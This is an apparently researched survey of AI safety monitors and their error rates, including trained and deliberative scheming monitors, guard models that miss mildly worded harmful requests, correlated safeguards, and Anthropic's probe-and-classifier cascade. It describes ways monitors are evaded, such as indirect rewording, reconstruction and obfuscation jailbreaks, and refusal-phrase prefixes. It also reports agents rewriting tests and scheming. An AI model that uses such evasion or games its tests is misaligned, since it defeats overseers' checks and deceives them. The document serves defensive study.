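A model on this line that misses 70% of misbehaviour raises false alarms on about 20% of harmless answers. It flags 30% of the bad answers and 20% of the good ones, which is only slightly better than flagging a random quarter of everything. A model on the line that misses 10% has a false-alarm rate of about 45%. That looks worse, but the gap between the share of bad answers it flags and the share of good ones has grown from 10 points to 45. (The correlation is moderate, at −0.54, so individual models can be well off the line.)

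In *can weak ai watch strong ai*, a pilot with only 20 coding tasks, Llama 3.1 8B raised no false alarms but caught only one of eight bad runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught four of the eight but also flagged 58% of the runs labelled clean. By reading Haiku's explanations, the author found that the coding agent had been rewriting the tests it was supposed to pass, which the author had not thought to label as misbehaviour. With the labels corrected, Haiku's false-alarm rate falls almost to zero, and the monitors that had raised no false alarms turn out to have missed the test rewriting.

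### How much size and prompting help

Within a family, the larger model usually misses less misbehaviour. Ranked by fewest misses, GPT-5-Mini is first and GPT-5-Nano fourteenth, while Gemini-2.5-Flash is second and its Lite version ninth. The Qwen3 models also rank in order of size. Size is a less reliable predictor across families. Llama-3.1-8B missed less than GPT-oss-120b, mostly because it flagged much more.

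The middle of the ranking may be unreliable. GPT-4o-mini ranks fourth on misses and Qwen3-14B twelfth, yet in the detailed results GPT-4o-mini missed more than Qwen3-14B under both main prompts. Yang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

One of those two prompts asks the monitor only for a verdict, and the other also asks for quotations that support it. Asking for evidence cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's misses from 15% to 7% but raised its false alarms from 36% to 58%, even though the prompt told the monitor to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Qwen3-14B is an exception, since its misses fell from 30% to 20% and its false alarms from 39% to 36%.

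How much a developer gains by paying for a stronger monitor depends on the question the monitor has to answer. *AutoRAS* (2026) used monitors to recognise nine types of ordinary task failure in 100 runs, which makes 900 yes-or-no judgements. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators 94.9% of the time at a cost of $0.31, and GPT-5.4 agreed 96.4% of the time for $4.89. The stronger model cost about sixteen times as much, but the small difference in agreement may understate its advantage, because most of the correct answers may have been "no". If each run had one type of failure, a monitor that always answered "no" would have scored 89%.

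A model's tendency to flag too much or too little also varies from test to test. GPT-5-Nano had the sixth-lowest false-alarm rate in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, but it was notably prone to flagging harmless responses in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

### Training a small monitor on known misbehaviour

Open models are cheap to run but tended to do worse than proprietary ones, so Yang and colleagues tried to improve one by training. They used 153,581 labelled answers to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has four billion parameters, to detect misbehaviour. They trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, on one graphics card. The training data covered safety violations and sycophancy but not specification gaming, so the last two rows of the table show whether the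 training helped with a kind of misbehaviour the monitor had not been trained to detect.

| Test samples | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, code | 59% | 0% | 29% | 2% |
| Safety, questions | 17% | 12% | 51% | 17% |
| Sycophancy, questions | 54% | 17% | 5% | 16% |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | 62% | 17% | 6% | 25% |
| Specification gaming, code | 49% | 70% | 35% | 7% |
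| Specification gaming, questions | 33% | 35% | 11% | 2% |

After training, the monitor was almost perfect at spotting insecure code, although some of that improvement may come from recognising the dataset's style, since the training and test code were built in the same way. For sycophancy, it missed far fewer cases but raised more false alarms. It missed 70% of cases of specification gaming in code, up from 49% before training.

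Training on a single kind of misbehaviour had more lopsided effects. A monitor trained only on insecure code missed 86% of the specification gaming in code. One trained only on sycophantic answers to questions missed at most 21% of the misbehaviour in any category, but it did so by flagging between 64% and 93% of the harmless answers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains from training do not reliably carry over to unseen misbehaviour. After training, the monitor flagged 30% of the answers that involved specification gaming in code, down from 51%, which is clearly too few for a developer who needs to catch it. But the share of honest answers it flagged also fell, from 35% to 7%, so the gap between the two rates widened from 16 to 23 points. The monitor had become more reluctant to flag anything unfamiliar, but no worse at telling gaming answers from honest ones.

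The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B to see whether the first model had been too small. Misses on specification gaming in code rose from 43% to 78%, while false alarms fell from 47% to 0.7%, about one false alarm in the whole set. Where false alarms are a serious problem, that is the better monitor, even though it misses most cases.

The larger model, Qwen3-8B, also transferred some of what it learned to another kind of misbehaviour. After training only on sycophantic answers to questions, it missed 12% of the specification gaming in questions, down from 37%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 13% to 21%. The benefit did not extend to specification gaming in code, where it flagged 79% of the honest answers.

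A yes-or-no verdict cannot show whether a lower threshold would have recovered the missed cases. For that, the monitor has to produce a score.

### Deliberative monitors

Another 2026 project trained monitors that do give scores, but for detecting agents that scheme. An agent schemes when it pursues a goal nobody authorised and hides this from the people overseeing it. The monitors receive only a record of the agent's actions, such as its commands, file edits and final report, and none of its private reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this action-only monitoring. The monitors aren't given the agent's written reasoning because it may not reflect why the agent acts, and training may teach the agent to hide its intentions there.

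Real examples of scheming are scarce, so most of the training data came from staged or synthetic runs. The project used up to 8,688 of these runs from five sources. Two of the sources, STRIDE and Gloom, are methods for generating records of scheming agents. The others contain covert sabotage in code and harmful actions by agents working in a command line.

For each run, the researchers gave a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a detailed description of scheming and asked it to write an assessment. Each assessment listed the relevant observations, gave the best innocent explanation and the best guilty one, weighed them, and assigned a score. If the score disagreed with the known label, Gemini tried again with guidance based on that label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the assessments, and the researchers kept the best one for each run if it was good enough. They used these to train the small model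 to produce the assessment and score from a short prompt and the agent's actions. This supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning that rewarded well-calibrated scores added a little more.

### The area that matters at low false-alarm rates

Scores from different monitors are hard to compare directly. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), monitors give scores from 0 to 10 but use different parts of the scale. The paper therefore sets each monitor's threshold separately to give a 5% false-alarm rate on the same kind of data.

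The deliberative-monitor project instead averages over many thresholds. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the whole curve is the AUROC from the first section. Much of that area lies at false-alarm rates of 50% or 80%, where nobody would run a monitor. The partial area under the curve counts only the part where the false-alarm rate is at most 20%. Dividing by the width of that range turns it into an average recall:

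average recall = (area under the curve from F = 0 to F = 0.2) / 0.2

A perfect monitor scores 1 on this version and guessing scores 0.1.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how many harmful cases they catch at low false-alarm rates. In a hypothetical example, the first monitor catches 60% of harmful cases with no false alarms, and its recall rises in a straight line to 100% as the false-alarm rate goes to 100%. The second starts at zero recall and rises in a straight line to 100% at a false-alarm rate of 40%. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. At false-alarm rates up to 20%, however, the first has an average recall of 64% and the second only 25%, so the first is much more useful in that range.

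The partial area is still a lenient measure for a monitor that reads everything, because 95% of the range it covers lies above a false-alarm rate of 1%. Two monitors with the same partial area could therefore perform very differently at the 0.05% false-alarm rate that a system blocking users might need.

### Trained small models against prompted large ones

The researchers tested the monitors on six datasets not used in training. These cover sabotage of machine-learning research, office work, personal assistants, computer system configuration, and agents that operate a computer's screen. Averaged over all six, a trained Qwen3.5-27B had a higher partial area than the small commercial models Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and it cost less per case. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written its training material. This is less surprising given that Gemini had the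 detailed description and help from the correct labels when it wrote the assessments.

The strongest prompted models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, remained more accurate than the trained 27-billion-parameter model but cost substantially more. The cost comparison covers only running the monitor on one more case. A developer also has to pay to train and host the model, which is easier to justify with ten million cases a day than with ten thousand. The trained monitor also writes out its assessment every time, so it lacks one of the savings of a single-token guard such as Shieldstral.

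After training, the larger model still beat the smaller one in every family the researchers tried. More training data also helped, with diminishing returns, and the smaller models gained the most. Adding a new source of data did not always help, but the sources that differed most from the original one brought the largest improvements.

### Where training can replace size

When misbehaviour resembles the training data, training a small model can improve detection more than switching to a larger one. Without training, switching from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B reduced misses on insecure code from 59% to 15% but raised false alarms from 29% to 40%. Training Qwen3-4B reduced misses to 0% and false alarms to 2%. Results from the deliberative monitors suggest that such gains can also carry over to different kinds of agents and workplaces. However, their test sets mostly involve agents that sabotage a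 task or secretly pursue a second one, and the monitors were trained on both.

Training is a much less dependable substitute when the misbehaviour is of a new kind. In *RH-Detect*, training a monitor on either of the benchmark's two tracks gave it a nearly perfect AUROC on that track but an AUROC at about chance level or below on the other. AUROC does not depend on the threshold chosen, so greater caution cannot explain the drop, as it partly could for Yang and colleagues' monitor. Using a larger model did not solve the problem of detecting specification gaming in code either. The untrained Qwen3-8B missed 43% of it, compared with 49% for Qwen3-4B, but had a higher false alarm rate, at 47% compared with 35%.

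Some errors occur because the monitor lacks relevant information. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model 40 records of agents' actions and asked which agents had cheated to get their score. The model missed 65% of the cheating and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. It saw the task, the agent's actions and the result, but not how the grading system had arrived at that result. It could therefore see what an agent had tried, but not whether the attempt had affected the score.

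## Harmful requests in mild wording: what monitors miss

A monitor can miss a harmful request because the wording is mild, even when it has all the information it needs. Target models have the same weakness, so the requests the monitor misses tend to be the ones the target will answer. An ordinary recall figure does not show this overlap.

### Recall on the requests the target would answer

Developers train target models to refuse harmful requests, so a monitor that reads requests is a second line of defence. Flagging a request that the target would refuse anyway does not prevent a harmful answer, though it may help to identify a user who keeps trying. Conditional recall counts only the harmful requests that the target would answer, and measures the share of them that the monitor flags.

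Suppose a target model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 80, and answers 20. A monitor flags 78 of the refused requests and 4 of the answered ones. Its overall recall is 82%, but its conditional recall is 20%. Without the monitor, users would get 20 harmful answers, and with it they get 16. Another monitor flags 52 of the refused requests and 18 of the answered ones. Its overall recall is 70%, but it lets through two harmful answers.

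If the target refuses a share r of harmful requests, then

overall recall = r × recall on refused requests + (1 − r) × conditional recall

The better the target is at refusing, the less conditional recall affects the overall figure. Average error rates obscure the problem for the same reason. The first monitor misses 18 of the 100 requests. If its misses were unrelated to the target's, three or four would be among the 20 requests the target answers. In the example, 16 are, so the same miss rate lets through more than four times as many harmful answers.

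### The same request in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured conditional recall with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model rewrote them so that each had three versions with the same aim. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version spells it out with nothing softened.

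Two language models checked every set of three versions, and two people checked a sample of 100 sets. The people judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets. They usually agreed on which version was indirect, but they reproduced the full order of the three in only 38% and 33% of cases. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt wording.

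The target was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne gave it each version eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It always refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer one.

To check whether the softer wording had made the requests mild enough that the target was right to answer them, Karne had two automatic graders compare the answers with the original requests. For 297 of the 344 requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people read 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

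Karne then ran seven monitors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts. Four were guard models that read only the request. Two were activation probes on the target, and the seventh was Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. The last column of the table shows how many of the 344 requests had a wording that the monitor missed and the target answered.

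| Monitor | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Recall on refused, indirect | Conditional recall, indirect | Let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
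| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

As the wording got blunter, every monitor flagged more requests and the target model answered fewer. On a test set of blunt requests, Llama Guard 3 would have a recall of 94% and gpt-oss-safeguard would come last. On the 344 requests that matter most, the order is reversed. gpt-oss-safeguard is also much larger than the other guards. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

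In each column, the target refused some requests and answered others, so the gap could arise because the ones it answered were on milder topics. Karne split the indirect requests into eight topics and pooled the four guards' results. In every topic, the guards caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9. Topic therefore can't explain the whole gap, although severity within a topic might contribute.

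A second target, Qwen3-32B, answered even more of the indirect requests, 482 of the 647. It refused 470 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording. Of these, the best guard let through 195 and the worst 422.

At a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%, every monitor let through at least 298 of the 344 requests, and Qwen3Guard let through all of them. At 10%, which might suit the first stage of a cascade, WildGuard let through 39, but Llama Guard 3 let through 272. The choice of ordinary traffic used to set the thresholds also affected the results. The thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. When Karne reset them to flag 1% of that collection, Qwen3Guard let through 330 requests instead of 245.

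These results are for single requests in English and guards that don't see the target's answer. A guard that reads the answer has more evidence, since the answer to an indirect request can be explicit. But the wording of an answer can also mislead a guard. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that adding refusal phrases to the start of a harmful response can change a guard's verdict to harmless.

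### When two checks miss the same cases

The target model's own refusals act as another check alongside the monitor, but on direct wording the two often missed the same requests. Llama Guard 3 missed 23% of all requests, but about 46 of the 71 that the target answered. If its misses were independent of the target's, it would have missed about 16 of those 71.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general rule. If two checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, then

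share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero for unrelated misses, and then the miss rates simply multiply.

When two checks are combined, the correlation between their misses can matter more than the quality of either check. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one judge.

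Yang could not determine how far the judges shared a way of judging and how far some actions were just hard for any judge. The rules also had limits. They missed 53% of the actions in a collection from areas they were not written for, and an attacker who knew them could avoid them. (People who review a classifier's decisions can share its blind spots too.)

Karne tried the same remedy by flagging a request if either of two monitors flagged it. At a total false-alarm rate of 1%, the best pair let through 163 of the 344 requests, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard let through alone. All seven monitors together let through 184. Averaging two monitors' scores helped in only one of 21 pairs, which let through 133.

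Karne attributes this to monitors missing the same kind of request. That seems right for the 344 requests as a group, which were hard for all seven monitors. Within the group, however, the best pair let through 163 requests, only 14 more than if the two monitors' misses had been unrelated. The false-alarm limit probably mattered more, because two monitors sharing a 1% allowance must each use a stricter threshold than one monitor using all of it.

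### Evidence from activations

The probes didn't detect intentions concealed by the wording, even though they read the target's activations. To see why, Karne computed a "harm reading" for each request. Karne averaged the target's activations separately over 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and used the difference between the averages to define a direction. The reading measures how far a request's activations lie along that direction, in units of the standard deviation among ordinary prompts.

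Requests that the target refused had average readings of 3.1 in indirect wording and 4.9 in blunt wording. Those it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 in all three wordings. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was 2.1, between the averages of the two groups. For the 344 requests, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 units from the blunt version to the softest one that the target answered. A monitor built on this reading therefore loses its signal on the requests that the target answers, which are the ones it is needed for. Qwen3Guard's own activations followed a similar pattern, with a drop of 2.1 units for the same requests.

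How many harmful prompts a probe catches also depends on where it reads the activations. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 activation-based monitors on 15 open models, using reworded harmful and harmless prompts. They treated each model's refusals as a monitor's flags. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught only 23% of the harmful prompts when it read the activations at the end of the user's message, but 44% when it read them just before the reply.

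Latent Guard looks better at the later position, but by then the model's activations reflect its decision whether to refuse. It caught 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused there and 18% of those it answered, so it was largely detecting refusals that were about to happen anyway. The 18% is hard to interpret because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by looking for set phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

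The probe's reading depended much less on the model's own decision when taken at the end of the user's message. But a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on more examples, separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models. Better-trained probes did about as well as ordinary text classifiers trained on the same examples. The wording of a prompt can therefore lead the probe and the target model to the same error, even if the probe's reading doesn't depend on the target's decision.

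### Changing the verdict without changing the text

The flag rates and activation readings are correlations. Karne also intervened on Qwen3Guard using steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. Karne used half of the requests to compute an "explicitness direction", the average shift in activations from the indirect version of a request to the blunt one. Karne then added this direction to the activations for indirect requests from the other half that the target had answered, without changing their text.

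The table gives the share of these requests that the guard flagged. A push of 1 equals the average shift from indirect to blunt.

| Size of push | Explicitness direction | Same, with harm direction removed | Direction from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

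The random pushes had the same size and almost no effect, so disturbing the guard is not enough to make it flag. The third column tests whether "explicitness" is distinct from harm. Karne removed the part of the push along the guard's harm direction, and about half of the effect remained at medium strength. For the fourth column, Karne computed the direction from harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels, and that direction worked nearly as well.

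Karne says these results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The experiment covers only one guard, and removing one direction doesn't remove everything the guard represents about harm. The experiment also applied the pushes only to harmful requests. A push that makes the guard flag 100% of them might make it flag many harmless requests too.

### Training on every wording

If wording misleads the guard, a developer can train it on the same request worded several ways. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept 197 for testing, then reset the threshold after each round of training so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. In the table, conditional recall is for indirect requests in the test set. One of the two false-alarm rates is measured on XSTest, the set of harmless prompts with alarming words described in the section on guard models. The last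 column averages recall over 24 sets of harmful prompts from other sources.

| Training data | Conditional recall | False alarms, indirect harmless text | False alarms, XSTest | Recall, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
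| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests in three wordings almost eliminated the misses, but the guard began to flag 16% of harmless text in indirect wording. All the indirect examples it was trained on were harmful, so it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings largely fixed this.

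The guard still flagged harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Karne first tried adding harmless prompts to the training data from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. The false alarm rate on XSTest fell by only about one point, and recall on the other sources dropped from 55% back to 44%. OR-Bench prompts are often indirect, so the guard seems to have learned that indirect wording is safe. For the last row of the table, Karne used harmless requests with alarming words in all three wordings and added a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text. This halved the false alarm rate on XSTest, but it was still twelve times as high as before training.

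The training and test rewrites came from the same process, so recall on the other sources is a better test. The gain there is less impressive. Untrained Qwen3Guard reached 53% recall on those sources when Karne loosened its threshold to a 2% false-alarm rate, which doubled the false alarms on ordinary prompts. At that threshold, it flagged only 1.6% of XSTest. The advantage of training is much clearer on indirect requests, because the untrained guard caught only 68% of them even at a 10% false-alarm rate.

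The same training had much the same effect on Llama Guard 3 but increased false alarms more. Its conditional recall rose from 5% to about 90%, while its false alarm rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 30%, or to 13% with the final recipe. Karne did not retrain any of the probes.

### False alarms from harmless wording

Target models make the opposite error for similar reasons. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that a single word can make small open models refuse a harmless request, and that they refuse harmful requests less often when such words are replaced.

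In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this error in 15 models used as guards for text, images, audio and video. They paired harmless images, recordings and videos with instructions from known attacks, such as a request for detailed steps to perform the activity shown. The original attacks put the harmful content in the image or recording. These pairs had none, so every flag was a false alarm. On average, the models flagged 46% of the image pairs, 29% of the audio pairs and 39% of the video pairs.

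Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged about 2% of queries from the image collection with their original questions, and 37% when images from the collection were paired with the borrowed instructions. OmniGuard-7B, a dedicated guard, flagged only 3% of those pairs, but it caught just 8% of cases in which harmless-looking text and a harmless-looking image were harmful together, while Gemini caught 71%.

Fine-tuning on attacks increased false alarms in several models. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, a general model with nine billion parameters, it raised average recall on attacks from 33% to 81%, but false alarms rose from 4% to 19% on the image pairs and from 12% to 74% on the video pairs. The harmful training examples included attacks with instructions of this kind, while the harmless examples came mostly from ordinary question sets. The model may therefore have learned to treat the instructions themselves as a sign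 of harm, much as Karne's guard did with indirect wording.

Wang and colleagues also replaced entire text prompts with a repeated placeholder word, which left the models nothing to judge. Most of the models flagged few or none, but GPT-4o-mini flagged 19%. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the smallest model in the comparison, flagged all of them, even though it had an F1 of 0.90 on BeaverTails, a standard benchmark of harmful and harmless text.

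## Anthropic's two-stage screen for weapons-related requests

Many of Karne's requests got past monitors because their wording was mild. Attackers also disguise requests on purpose. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer despite the target's training and its monitors, and a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks worry Anthropic most because a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, according to its February 2026 risk report.

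Anthropic's defence is a family of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what Claude may help with, and language models generate training examples from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked prompts and another checked responses. According to Anthropic, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

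In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. A linear probe on the target model's activations screens every exchange, and a separate classifier checks only those the probe flags.

### Reading the prompt and the response together

If one classifier sees only the prompt and another sees only the response, an attacker can make both texts look harmless. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful question into pieces, for example scattered through a computer program, and asks the target model to assemble and answer it. An obfuscation attack gets the target model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so a classifier that sees only the answer may misclassify it as cooking advice.

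An exchange classifier judges the response in the context of the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks the exchange again every few tokens while the target model writes its reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used their existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the exchange classifier, with no special training for that role.

They then paid outsiders to attack both designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" was any attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. With so few cases, the drop could be chance. At the old rate, one would expect about four in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer would occur roughly a fifth of the time. The exchange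 classifier also used 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model now checked the responses instead of a smaller one.

Disguising a request also makes the target model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Because the two attacks lowered the score by different amounts, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

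### From activations to a score

At each token t, the system joins the activations from all of the target's layers into one long list, ψ_t. The probe then computes a logit:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

The first part, w · ψ_t, is the weighted sum of activations from the first section, and b is a learned constant. The sigmoid function converts the logit into a number between 0 and 1:

p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t))

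A logit of −4, for example, gives 0.02.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one alarming word in a biology lesson should not stop the reply. During training, the probe therefore averages the last 16 logits:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −3.25, which converts to 0.04. The high-scoring token alone would have given 0.9997. Sixteen tokens with a logit of 2 keep the average at 2, so a sustained harmful passage still stands out. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

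In use, the system replaces this window with an exponential moving average, which is easier to run because it stores only one number:

m_t = a × z_t + (1 − a) × m_(t−1)

The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades. The system acts as soon as the moving average crosses a threshold, so its decision depends on the highest value the moving average reaches rather than the mean over the whole exchange. A short dangerous passage can have little effect on the mean over a long prompt, and in earlier experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier they tested.

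Training the probe is awkward because each example has a single label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless chemistry and only one goes on to nerve agents. If every token counted equally, the identical openings would have opposite labels, and training would push the probe towards 0.5 on both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weighted the tokens by the probe's own scores:

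loss = Σ u_t × L_t, where u_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

L_t is the usual penalty for a wrong score at token t, and the sum over s covers all the tokens in the exchange. A token with an average logit of 3 gets about 1,100 times as much weight as one with an average logit of −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it gives a high score once the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, most of the penalty falls on the passage with the highest score. This discourages false alarms, which is important because one flag is enough to cut off a reply.

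Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. More attacks succeeded when they removed either the averaging or the weighting, and the most succeeded when they removed both. The probe also did worse when it read fewer layers. When it read all of them, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. That was almost as good as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one about a third of its size, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The researchers cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how the probe handles longer inputs, a problem Google worked on for Gemini.

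### One exchange through both stages

Suppose a user has told Claude to refer to certain chemicals as food flavorings and now asks for the full recipe. (The scores and thresholds in this example are invented.) While Claude restates the task, the probe's moving average stays around −5. Once the steps of the recipe start to appear, it rises to 1. This is above the escalation threshold of −1, so the system passes the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier reads the prompt and the reply so far, and returns a logit of 3. The system then combines the two scores:

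z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The result is 0.55 + 1.35 = 1.9. If the refusal threshold is 1.5, the system blocks the rest of the reply.

Suppose a student asks why mixing two cleaning products gives off a toxic gas. The probe's score reaches 1 again, but the classifier returns −4. The combined score is −1.25, so the reply continues and the student notices a short delay at most.

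Because the probe's score counts toward the final decision, the system can refuse an exchange that the classifier alone would pass. For example, a probe score of 5 and a classifier score of −1 give a combined score of 2.3. The system's recall is therefore not the product of the two stages' recalls, but the probe can still cause a miss by itself if its score never rises above −1.

### Where the saving comes from

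Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems. The table sets the compute of the separate classifiers at 100.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
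| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 43 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, which the paper gives as roughly 40 times. In a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The probe itself costs almost nothing, so if running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on one exchange costs 1, the average cost is

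0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about 18 times less than running the classifier on everything. By the same measure, the two-classifier cascade costs 0.43, as calculated in the first section. Replacing its first classifier with a probe and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% cuts the cost about eightfold.

The rest of the 40-fold reduction comes from a classifier that uses less compute. If escalating 5.5% of traffic uses 3.5 units on the table's scale, running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic would use about 64, compared with 150 for the old exchange classifier. That is a 2.3-fold reduction, which multiplied by the 18-fold reduction from escalating only 5.5% of traffic gives about 42. The paper attributes a factor of three to the updated classifier, so some of its figures must be rough. Adding a probe in front of an existing classifier should therefore reduce compute by closer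 to 18-fold than 40-fold, at the same escalation rate.

Anthropic's figure of about 1% added compute fits these numbers, since 3.5% of the first version's 23.7% is 0.8%. However, Anthropic calculated the 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, and the live test was on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet models take less compute to run than Opus models, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to Sonnet's compute.

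### Why monitors with different errors work better together

If two monitors make unrelated errors, averaging their scores cancels some of those errors. Suppose a monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and on 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 3.09 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 18%. Now average the scores of two such monitors. The two centres stay where they are, but the standard deviation becomes

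√((1 + ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' scores among exchanges of the same kind. The curves get narrower, so a lower threshold gives the same false-alarm rate.

| Correlation between errors | Miss rate of the average, at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.5% |

A better single monitor, whose scores for harmful exchanges centred on 4.5, would miss 8% of them. Two weaker monitors would miss fewer if their correlation were 0.5, but not if it were 0.9. The second monitor therefore needs to make different mistakes from the first, even if it is no better overall.

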